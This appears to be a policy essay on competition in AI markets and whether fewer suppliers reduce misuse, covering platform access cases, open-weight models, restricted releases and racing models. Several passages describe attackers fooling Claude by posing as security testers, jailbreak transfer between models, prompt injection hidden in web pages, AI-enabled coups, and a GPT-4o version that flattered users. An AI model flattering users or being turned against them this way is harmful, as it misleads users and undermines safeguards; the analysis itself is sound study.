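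Meta says the Commission is letting some of the world's largest companies use a paid product for free (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). In its full decision, published in October, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressure justified the ban and that the fee restored real access (MLex, *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*). Meta's lawyers, Slaughter and May, say Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August. Meta has a useful precedent, because that court suspended a similar order involving the data company IMS Health in 2001 and the Commission later withdrew the order.

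Meta is right that OpenAI could survive without WhatsApp, since hundreds of millions of people already use ChatGPT directly. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and could pay for its next model without any WhatsApp users. Smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke may find it much harder to persuade people to install another app, so the ban was a greater threat to them than to the developers of leading models.

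### Apple, ChatGPT and Grok

In August 2025 xAI, which makes the assistant Grok, and the social network X sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas over Apple's decision to build ChatGPT into the iPhone's operating system. The plaintiffs alleged that the deal gave OpenAI exclusive access to valuable prompts from iPhone users, and that Apple disadvantaged Grok in its App Store. They argued that rivals, with fewer users and less data, could not grow enough to compete.

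Apple and OpenAI denied the claims and said their arrangement was never exclusive, according to Constantin (2026), in *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*. A non-exclusive contract can still work like an exclusive one if Apple never adds another assistant, but in January 2026 Apple announced that Google's Gemini would be the basis for its own next models, including those behind a new Siri. The ranking claim is also weakened by the fact that DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's US free chart in January 2025, soon after the ChatGPT integration launched.

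Internal company data would help to settle the main claim, that the deal kept Grok below workable scale. If 2% of ChatGPT's prompts came through Siri, the deal could hardly have had that effect. If 40% did, and few of those users tried anything else, the case would be much stronger.

In September 2026 xAI and X dropped their claims against Apple under a confidential settlement, but kept those against OpenAI. OpenAI asked to see the terms because they might undermine the remaining claims, according to Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*. The judge refused, holding that the settlement wasn't relevant, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*. No court has decided whether the iPhone deal was lawful.

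Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that it stole trade secrets to "jumpstart its hardware efforts" (Zimmermann, 2026, *Apple sues OpenAI over 'pervasive' theft of trade secrets*). A developer with its own device would depend less on Apple to reach users.

### What integration gives users

Owners of these channels have good reasons to build in a model. An assistant that can read a calendar and send messages is more useful than one in a separate window. A phone maker with its own model also avoids paying another developer's profit margin and can include the assistant at no extra charge. Payments for default placement help fund free browsers such as Firefox, and competition between bidders for that placement can lower phone prices.

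Integration also spreads new technology quickly. Google launched its AI search summaries in the US in May 2024 and reported more than 2 billion monthly users by July 2025. Very few of those people would have installed a new app to get the summaries.

Most of these benefits do not require the owner to exclude anyone. For months, Meta offered Meta AI inside WhatsApp while ChatGPT used the business interface. Security is the best reason for limits, because an assistant that can read messages and make payments could do serious damage if an attacker tricked it. A platform can reasonably check outside assistants before granting that access, but it should apply the same checks to its own.

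### Is tipping likelier close to the user?

*Foundation Models and Generative AI Applications* (2025) argues that tipping, lock-in and foreclosure are more likely downstream, where models reach users, than in chips, clouds and data, which have worried competition authorities a great deal. It says the risk is greatest on mobile devices, where models are becoming part of the operating system, and that agents are likely to increase it. It therefore recommends rules set in advance, based on the principles of the EU's Digital Markets Act, alongside ordinary competition cases.

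The argument is persuasive for phones because an agent needs more than a good model. To book a train, it may have to hear a voice command, read the calendar, open another app and pay. The owner of the operating system controls whether it can do each of these things. If 40% of requests need functions that rivals cannot use, a rival with a flawless model can complete at most 60%, while the owner's assistant could complete 90% with a worse model.

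The European Commission has accepted much of this reasoning. On 16 July 2026 it ordered Google to give competing assistants equal access to Android features, according to Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*. The Commission said Gemini was "uniquely placed to become the leading AI offering on mobile devices". Google has until 1 August 2027 to carry out most of the measures.

The order works through Android, which the DMA already covers, and so follows Tyagi's recommendation to regulate AI as a feature of designated services. The DMA also lists virtual assistants as a separate category, but Constantin notes that the Commission had not designated any by September 2026. European broadcasters asked it in March to consider assistants such as Siri. A month later, the Commission's review of the law found no need to amend it for AI.

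The cases in this section fit the downstream theory, but they don't prove it. Authorities already knew the markets for search, phones and messaging well, so they were likely to find AI cases there first. Many upstream markets are also more concentrated, especially chip packaging and memory. Concentration there comes mainly from the cost and difficulty of production, and a developer can sometimes add a second supplier quickly, as OpenAI did once Microsoft relaxed its exclusivity.

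Market shares are mixed evidence on whether platform owners can shut rivals out. ChatGPT's share of chatbot visits fell sharply during 2025, so the market was not tipping further towards the leader. Microsoft's Copilot trails far behind even though it comes with Windows. But the share of Google's Gemini more than tripled, and Google owns Android and the leading search engine.

Better models could also explain Gemini's growth. An authority could separate the two causes by comparing Gemini's growth on Android phones with its growth on iPhones and Windows laptops, where Google does not control the operating system. Similar growth everywhere would suggest that people liked the model, while much faster growth on Android would suggest that distribution mattered more.

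Apple's choice of Gemini adds to the concern because Google's technology could soon support the built-in assistants on most phones outside China. However, Apple said the models would run on its own devices and servers, so Google may be paid without getting the users or their data. Apple could also change suppliers without its customers having to change assistants.

For now, the argument that owners of downstream products can shut out rival models is strongest for agents on phones, weaker for chatbots that people can open in any browser, and weakest for businesses that buy models through an API. The Android order offers a way to test this argument. If rival assistants gain many users after Google opens the restricted features, lack of access was holding them back; otherwise, their main problem was probably quality, brand or users' habits.

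## Does having fewer suppliers make misuse easier to prevent?

If the companies that control phone platforms, cloud services and search engines shut out rival models, both ordinary customers and criminals would have fewer models to choose from. Misuse can come from a customer, from an intruder who takes over someone else's system, or from the supplier itself. Having fewer suppliers helps most against dangerous customers, and only for abilities that no open-weight model has matched yet. But it also lets a single flaw affect more people and gives a supplier, or a government that controls one, more power to abuse.

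### What a few suppliers can do

A supplier that runs its own model can check who its customers are, block their requests and close their accounts. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's safeguards against misuse of Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Anthropic trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Smaller AI systems, called classifiers, read each conversation and block anything that looks harmful. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who gets slightly past them usually still can't reach anything dangerous. The company also analyses past use for signs of abuse.

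Much of this work is a fixed cost, which a large supplier can spread over more sales. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards in the month before the launch. A large supplier also sees more attacks, which helps it recognise new ones.

A small market is also easier for governments to supervise. *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026), a newsletter from the US law firm Cravath, summarises an executive order of 2 June that asks developers to voluntarily give the government access to certain frontier models up to 30 days before release. If a team of testers needs a month for each model, it can test twelve models a year. That is enough for five developers that each release two models a year, but fifty developers releasing at the same rate would need nine teams.

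### The weakest supplier

Suppose each supplier independently stops a harmful request 90% of the time, and a person tries every supplier once until one complies. With n suppliers, the chance of success is

1 − 0.9ⁿ.

If each supplier independently stops 90% of harmful requests, someone who tries every supplier will get 10% of those requests through with one supplier, 27% with three and 65% with ten. The quality of the safeguards matters as much as the number of suppliers. If each supplier stopped 99% of harmful requests, ten of them together would let through about 10%, the same as one supplier that stops 90%.

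The calculation also assumes one attempt per supplier. Someone who can rephrase a request ten times, with the same 10% chance of success each time, has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once against a monopolist. A monopolist is therefore safer only if it notices the failed attempts and closes the account.

The table shows how often a harmful request succeeds under different assumptions. Except in the second row, each supplier stops 90% of requests.

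| Assumption | 1 supplier | 3 suppliers | 10 suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent safeguards | 10% | 27% | 65% |
| Independent safeguards that stop 99% | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| Half of requests get the same answer everywhere | 10% | 19% | 38% |
| Half of refusals lead every supplier to ban the person | 10% | 17% | 18% |
| An open-weight model can do 40% of the harmful tasks | 46% | 56% | 79% |

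When safeguards are correlated, meaning that the same requests get past all of them, a would-be misuser gains less by trying several suppliers. Attacks carry over from one model to another, but unevenly. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues developed attacks on open-weight models and tried them on closed ones. The attacks worked in more than 80% of tests on GPT-3.5, about 50% on GPT-4 and about 2% on Claude 2.

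Shared bans make a bigger difference. If a share w of refusals leads every supplier to ban the person, the chance of success becomes

0.1 × (1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r), where r = 0.9(1 − w).

When w is one half, going from three suppliers to ten barely changes the result. Ten rivals that share warnings could therefore stop more misuse than three that don't, provided the law lets them share. A later section examines whether it does.

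But a ban works only if suppliers recognise the person who comes back. In June 2026 Anthropic alleged that Alibaba had used 25,000 fraudulent accounts to collect roughly 29 million exchanges from Claude, according to Cravath. Each account averaged about 1,160 exchanges, so it could look like a fairly ordinary customer's. If half the banned people returned under new names, ten suppliers would let through 30% of harmful requests instead of 18%.

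### The floor set by open-weight models

In the last row of the table, a person who wants help with a task the open-weight model can do always succeeds, because anyone with the hardware can remove the model's safeguards and run it in private. Even a monopolist with perfect safeguards could not push the success rate below 40%.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how far open-weight models trail closed ones at cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that monitoring, bans and withdrawal all depend on control over access, which a developer permanently gives up when it publishes a model's parameters. In its tests of short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched the best closed models released four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks, it matched a closed model nearly seven months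 older. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

These models also refuse much less often. The safety non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its risky cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its cyber test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow help with developing cyberattacks, and that they block fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the US models it used for comparison. However, CAISI called the model's overall record on safeguards and security mixed.

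Closed models still have abilities worth guarding. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested a model that the Chinese company Moonshot planned to release with open weights in July. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the best US models completed 28.5. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, it never gained full control of a target, but the best models did so for about 20 of the flaws. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks.

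Both evaluations measure what a model can do in a laboratory, and the simulated networks had no one defending them. The results still suggest that a merger between closed developers would not prevent attacks that an open-weight model can already carry out. Having fewer closed suppliers could help prevent attacks that open-weight models cannot yet carry out, but only for several months, until the next good open-weight release.

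Authorities should also weigh the benefits that would be lost by discouraging open-weight releases. When a hospital runs an open-weight model itself, the supplier cannot withdraw the model or read the patients' data. Cybersecurity defenders also use these models. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to help protect itself during a breach involving OpenAI.

### When one flaw reaches everyone

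Suppose each model has a 10% chance a year of developing a serious flaw that intruders can use. If one model serves everyone, there is a 10% chance that everyone is exposed at once. If ten unrelated models each serve a tenth of customers, there is a 65% chance that at least one develops such a flaw, but almost no chance that all do. The average number of victims is the same in both cases, so ten models are the better choice when a total failure does more than ten times the damage of a failure at one supplier, as it might if every hospital in a region lost its records system on the same day.

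*CyberInsecurity*, a 2003 paper by Dan Geer and other security researchers, warned that the dominance of Microsoft Windows had created a monoculture, in which nearly everyone runs the same software and one attack can spread everywhere. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. That was an accident, but an attacker who controlled the update could have reached the same machines.

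Agents create a similar danger. An attacker may trick an agent into handing over files by hiding instructions in a web page or an email. Once the trick works against a dominant model, the attacker can try it on every company that uses the model.

Research on algorithmic monoculture mostly concerns decisions rather than attacks. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that employers who all rank applicants with the same algorithm can make worse hires overall than if each relied on its own judgement, even when the algorithm is more accurate. When the algorithm misjudges an applicant, no employer assesses that applicant independently.

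Models from different suppliers can still make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Five suppliers may therefore have far fewer than five independent sets of weaknesses. This overlap makes it less useful for a criminal to try several suppliers, but a weakness they share is more dangerous because it can be exploited in all their models.

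Customers also need another supplier they can switch to when a model fails. Many of the companies in IBM's survey could not switch quickly, so they would have to keep using a flawed model or stop work. But the supplier of a closed model can repair it for everyone at once. After researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier within about two weeks. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases but also leads to more refusals of harmless coding requests.

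### Restricted release: Claude Mythos

A developer can also limit misuse by choosing its customers. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, it gave access to about 50 organisations so they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Begins Project Glasswing to Hunt Software Flaws With AI* lists Apple, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners.

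Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their defensive work. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Repairs were slower than discovery. Maintainers of open-source software had patched 75 of 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, although many of the reports were still recent.

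A head start helps defenders only if fixes reach users before attackers' tools improve. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within six to 12 months. An October study listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

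Glasswing's benefits extend beyond its partners, since a repair to Linux protects everyone who runs it. But partners also gained an advantage over their competitors. Several said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before, a pace that a security firm without access would struggle to match. At one partner bank, the model helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, and rival banks might have wanted the same protection for their customers.

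In ProMarket, Madhavi Singh argued that the programme could entrench large companies, because Google could secure its browser while smaller competitors could not, and CrowdStrike had a tool that smaller security firms lacked. Singh also warned that AI companies have exaggerated dangers before, citing OpenAI's initial refusal to release GPT-2, whose predicted harms never appeared. The comparison with Mythos is weak, because AISI recorded one of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had ever seen. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted the case for giving the software industry time to prepare.

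The security case and the competition concern can both be right, because partners were chosen partly for their size. When Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, it estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by reach is a sensible way to decide whose software to repair first, but it also favours organisations that already reach many people, even if nobody intends to harm their rivals.

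The OECD calls the competitive risk "foreclosure through selective access" and gives the Mythos release as its latest example. It warns that early partnerships with important incumbents can create implicit switching costs and "an undue competitive advantage", but does not estimate how many sales the excluded firms lost. Early access can also have no security purpose. Korinek and Vipra note that OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4, which put those companies ahead of their competitors.

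Anthropic has since widened access to Mythos. On 9 June it released Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but stronger safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. Security teams and life scientists can now apply for the less restricted version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. An application process is fairer to small firms than a list of invited partners, provided the criteria don't depend on size.

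### When a government controls access

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government barred foreign nationals, including those living in the US, from using it or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that officials feared hostile actors could bypass the safeguards. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack.

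The order removed little of that ability from the market. Anthropic repeated the demonstration with eight other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and all of them could do it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the weakest-supplier model also predicts it when a government restricts one supplier among many.

The order did deprive some defenders of a useful tool. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access to the earlier preview, while Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos kept it (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*). On 26 June the government let more than 100 US companies and institutions use Mythos 5 (The Business Times, 2026, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations*). It lifted the controls four days later. It had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6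 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

The June executive order asks developers to let the government help select the "trusted partners" that receive early access, so officials may help decide which companies get a head start. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, suggested that Europeans would not buy American models if they feared Washington might "flip the switch". If one supplier had dominated the market, they would have had no alternative during the shutdown.

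Amazon's role deserves an antitrust authority's attention because the company both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, and the order reportedly followed Amazon's intervention. No public evidence shows a commercial motive, and as an investor Amazon stood to lose from the shutdown. But if officials do not check competitors' reports independently, a company could use one to get a rival's product removed from the market.

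A government could also use its power over a supplier to change what the supplier's model does. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. He was probably referring to security, but officials who can withdraw a model could threaten to do so unless the supplier changes how it answers questions about an election. With fewer suppliers, they would have fewer companies to pressure.

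Korinek and Vipra write that if AI could do any cognitive task that people can, concentration would probably bring "an unprecedented accumulation of power" to whoever controlled it, including social and political power. They see competition policy as a check on that power, but warn that societies may have to sacrifice competition if AI becomes dangerous enough. They do not say how to choose when concentrated power and AI itself are both severe dangers.

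In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how a small group could use AI to seize power. Anyone who seizes a country today needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI that did their jobs would remove this obstacle. The researchers worry about systems built to obey one leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to the strongest AI abilities. They recommend that several independent groups share access to those abilities.

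More suppliers would mean more executives who could try to use their models to seize a state, but each would face rivals with comparable models. That should lower the chance that any attempt succeeds, unless one supplier is far ahead. The argument remains theoretical, since nobody has seized a state this way. A minor precedent for manipulation by someone inside a supplier came in May 2025, when xAI said that an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions had caused it to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Users noticed quickly because the replies were so odd, but a subtler change would be easier to detect if they could compare Grok's answers with those of other assistants.

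### What the misuse data show

Most evidence of actual misuse comes from suppliers. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic detected the campaign and banned the accounts, which supports the view that a supplier that controls its model can limit harm. But the attackers had already fooled the model by posing as legitimate security testers.

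Some attackers use more than one model. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks since February 2024. One of them, a Russian influence operation, used ChatGPT to write instructions for videos that it apparently made with another company's model. In November 2025, Google described Russian military hackers using malware that sent requests to an open-weight Alibaba model hosted on Hugging Face. Their use of an open-weight model does not show that closed suppliers had turned them away.

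Suppliers' misuse reports cover only the misuse that a supplier detects and decides to publish, so a careful supplier can look worse than a negligent one. A person who runs an open-weight model at home leaves no record with any supplier. The reports also omit the total number of harmful attempts, which is needed to calculate how often safeguards fail.

Even complete counts of misuse would not isolate the effect of concentration. During 2025, ChatGPT's share of chatbot visits fell, open-weight models improved, and all the leading models became better at cyberattacks. If misuse rose that year, any of these changes could explain it.

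The shutdown of Fable 5 offers a better test, because one leading model was unavailable for 18 days while its competitors stayed on sale. Other suppliers could check whether they received more harmful requests during those days, and whether users Anthropic had banned opened accounts with them. If most banned users gave up, the number of suppliers would matter much less than the weakest-supplier model implies.

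## Does competition make developers more careful or less?

The weakest-supplier calculation treated each developer's safeguards as fixed. But developers decide how long to test a model and how much to spend on making it safe, and their rivals affect those decisions. A developer may test less if it fears losing customers to a faster rival, or more if it fears losing them to a safer one. Both pressures exist, and which is stronger depends largely on whether customers can see a danger and whether it would hurt them rather than other people.

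### A race to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how rivalry could make developers careless. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins.

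The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while for a team with e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Between companies, e could represent how much of the prize the losers miss. Each team's capability is random and spread evenly between 0 and µ. When µ is large, capabilities usually differ so much that cutting precautions rarely changes who wins.

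Suppose two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 both start at a safety level of 0.8, and neither knows how capable either team is. If one team cuts its safety level to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning rather than losing is worth 0.8, so the team gains about 0.008. But it would have won half the time anyway, and each of those wins now carries an extra one-percentage-point risk of disaster, which reduces the gain by 0.005. The team still benefits overall, and its rival has the same incentive to cut safety.

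Both keep cutting until gain and cost are equal, at a safety level of 0.5. In general, with n teams, that happens at

s = µ/(en),

or at total safety if the formula gives more than 1. The two teams therefore face a 50% chance of disaster. Had both stayed at total safety, each would still have won half the time, and its expected payoff would have been 0.5 instead of 0.25.

The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to other cases. The last three columns give the chance of disaster.

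| Teams | Enmity (e) | Capability range (µ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 5 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

More teams usually raise the danger because each has a smaller chance of winning, and so less to lose by taking risks. More enmity between teams raises it because losing is worse for each of them. More information raises it because a team that knows its rivals' capabilities knows how far it can cut safety and still win. When every team knows all the capabilities, the most capable team wins, but its safety level is only its lead over the second-best team divided by the level of enmity, e. With µ = 1, that lead averages one-third with two teams and one-sixth with five.

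The last two rows show an exception, where five teams are safer than two because capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams cut precautions in this case. With five teams, a team cuts precautions if its capability is below 5, but such a team can win only if all five are below 5, and the chance of that is 3%.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, which competition authorities usually do not want. Their model also implies that public leaderboards are hazardous, although buyers and authorities rely on them to compare suppliers.

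### Which assumptions matter?

The model has a single prize that goes to one winner, and it leaves out customers who might prefer a safer product. In frontier AI in 2026, several firms earn large revenues and leads last for months, so a firm that comes second loses much less than it would in the model.

The model also favours monopoly by assuming that a developer loses everything in a disaster, which means a team with no rivals would choose total safety. A real monopolist would bear only part of the harm to other people and might still hurry to start earning revenue. The model therefore shows how rivalry can make developers less careful, but it can't show that a monopolist would be careful, because it assumes that already.

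The result is much weaker once the model includes customers. Suppose each unit of precaution still reduces a team's speed by one unit, but the team regains b units because buyers like safe products. The safety level then becomes µ/(en(1 − b)). In the two-team example, b = 0.5 is enough for total safety, while five teams would need b = 0.8.

Other researchers modelled the race differently. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han and colleagues modelled developers who copy whichever strategy has paid best. In their model, if a developer can achieve supremacy soon, those who ignore safety win at society's expense. If the race is long, society would benefit from more risk-taking under some conditions. Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri (2020) treated the race as a contest in which losers don't get their investment back. They concluded that the number of competitors would probably never be very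 large, because few teams could afford to enter.

### Safety as a collective-action problem

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that companies in most industries have three commercial reasons to make safe products: customers prefer them, courts award damages for unsafe ones, and regulators can impose penalties. All three authors worked at OpenAI at the time.

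Customer pressure, legal liability and regulation are all weaker safeguards in AI. Customers can't inspect a complex model, and even its developer may not know how it will fail. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product. A company can't pay more in damages than it has, so it has less reason to worry about the very worst outcomes. Regulators often lack the technical knowledge they need, and a developer may move to another country to escape strict rules.

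Suppose two developers each earn $10 billion if both spend three months testing, but only $6 billion if neither does, because accidents put customers off. If only one tests, it earns $4 billion and its rival earns $12 billion. Each developer earns more by skipping the tests, whatever the other does, so both skip them and earn $6 billion each instead of $10 billion. Askell and colleagues call this a collective-action problem.

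Now suppose the law makes a developer that skips testing pay $3 billion. If its rival tests, a developer earns $9 billion by skipping and $10 billion by testing. If its rival skips, it earns $3 billion by skipping and $4 billion by testing. Both developers therefore test. This is roughly how Askell and colleagues explain why drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety, even though they gain a lot from reaching the market early.

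"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" lists five conditions that help developers cooperate on safety without a law requiring it. Cooperation here means keeping up an acceptable level of precautions, and developers could still compete on everything else. It is easier when developers trust one another, when they all gain a lot if everyone is careful, and when they all lose heavily if everyone is careless. It also helps if a developer that is careful alone loses little and one that is careless alone gains little.

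OpenAI's founding charter expresses concern about a race "without time for adequate safety precautions" (quoted in Felstead (2025), *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). It promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and help it instead. In the race model, keeping this promise would reduce both enmity and the number of teams. But OpenAI would have to decide that its rival was careful enough, and Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, observes that each developer may believe it is the careful one.

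### How rivalry can reward care

An agent that deletes a client's files or invents a legal precedent costs the client money, so a supplier with a more reliable agent can win business. A monopolist's customers can complain but cannot switch to another supplier. Askell and colleagues accept that a company protected from new competitors would probably have less market incentive to be careful, though still some.

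Customers don't always reward safer behavior at first. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, sometimes to the point of endorsing dangerous decisions. OpenAI later said that tests with a small group of users had looked good, though some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off. Users posted examples online, and the company began withdrawing the update within three days of its release. Competition for users may have encouraged the flattery, but users' complaints helped end it quickly.

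Insurers could show buyers which models are riskier by charging more to cover them. But the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude claims involving AI. A company without cover has more reason to choose a safe model, but it can't use insurance prices to tell which models are safer.

Competition gives skilled staff more influence, because they are scarce and can join another developer. A developer with a reputation for carelessness may have to pay more to keep them. Under a monopoly, a researcher who objected to the employer's methods would have to give up frontier work to leave.

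Rivals also have a motive to publicise each other's failures. In July 2025 researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for launching Grok 4 without a safety report, and xAI published one the following month. But at least one large customer, the US Defense Department, did not seem troubled by a public failure. It announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million six days after Grok posted antisemitic messages on X that July, though officials had presumably negotiated it earlier.

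### The EU competition chief's view

Teresa Ribera, who oversees competition policy at the European Commission, believes that competition reduces the risks of AI. At a conference in New York on 17 September 2026, she also raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. In an extract released by the Commission, she said a key aim of her enforcement work was to stop large technology firms "leveraging their dominance of the past into AI".

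Ribera's view is easiest to defend if the danger is concentrated power, because more competitors would dilute that power almost by definition. In June she warned that economic, technological and informational power was increasingly "in the very same few hands", MLex (2026) reported. Three days before the New York speech, she again criticised the concentration of economic power and said EU regulation could help to identify problems with AI quickly, according to laSexta's *Teresa Ribera defiende regular la inteligencia artificial en la UE* (2026).

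Her view is harder to defend if the danger is that a developer releases a model too early, because each extra rival adds a reason to hurry. Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reported that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called for pacing frontier models the day before Ribera's speech. She seemed to have that danger in mind. The two positions are compatible if regulation limits how fast every developer can go and the developers compete within those limits.

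### Can safety demands help newcomers?

Developers don't all face the same pressure to be safe. In *Safety vs. Performance*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) studied what happens when the public and regulators watch a large incumbent more closely than a newcomer.

In their theoretical model, two companies, an incumbent and a newcomer, each train an AI model on a set of examples, labeling some with the most useful answers and the rest with the safest ones. Increasing the share of safe answers makes the AI model safer but less useful, unless the two kinds of answer coincide. A company suffers reputational damage if its AI model breaks a safety limit, and the incumbent's limit is stricter. Users choose whichever AI model performs better. The researchers calculate how much data the newcomer needs to match the incumbent.

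The safety limit puts a ceiling on the incumbent's performance, however much data it has. A newcomer with no safety limit can therefore match an incumbent that has unlimited data by using a finite amount. If G is the shortfall in performance that the limit imposes on the incumbent, the newcomer needs data in proportion to

G^(−1/ν),

where ν measures how quickly errors fall as data grows. With ν = 0.34, an estimate for language models, doubling the incumbent's shortfall cuts the data that the newcomer needs by a factor of nearly eight.

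When the incumbent's dataset is small, a newcomer has less of an opening because it needs about as much data as the incumbent. For larger datasets, a tenfold increase in the incumbent's data raises the newcomer's requirement only about 5.6-fold, and beyond a certain size, further growth doesn't raise it at all.

If the newcomer also has a safety limit, its advantage shrinks quickly. The amount of data it needs then depends on the difference between the two companies' shortfalls. Halving that difference multiplies the amount by about eight when the difference is large, and by about 15 or more when it is small.

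Closer scrutiny of dominant developers can make a market more competitive, but Jagadeesan and colleagues warn that newcomers enter by committing more safety violations, which they call "a race to the bottom for safety". When a newcomer takes 10% of the market from a dominant firm, the HHI falls by the same amount whether the newcomer has a better model or just weaker safeguards, so an authority that counts the entry as a benefit should find out how the newcomer gained its share.

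Large developers attract more attention. The FTC investigation that Ruberry reported targets OpenAI and Anthropic, and ChatGPT has extra duties under the EU's Digital Services Act because of its size. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from a much smaller company, refused none of SaferAI's risky tasks. That fits the model's prediction, but it doesn't show that weak safeguards won Z.ai any customers.

The model omits the cost of compute, which keeps out more newcomers than a lack of data does, and the cost of complying with safety rules. Compliance costs are largely fixed, so they weigh more on small firms, and uniform rules could protect incumbents. US officials suspect that AI companies know this. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions that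 would let them jointly limit development.

### What developers did in 2025 and 2026

Developers' own explanations are the most direct evidence of racing. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to let it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase overall risk. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it could show in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that it made little sense for one company to bind itself while competitors raced ahead.

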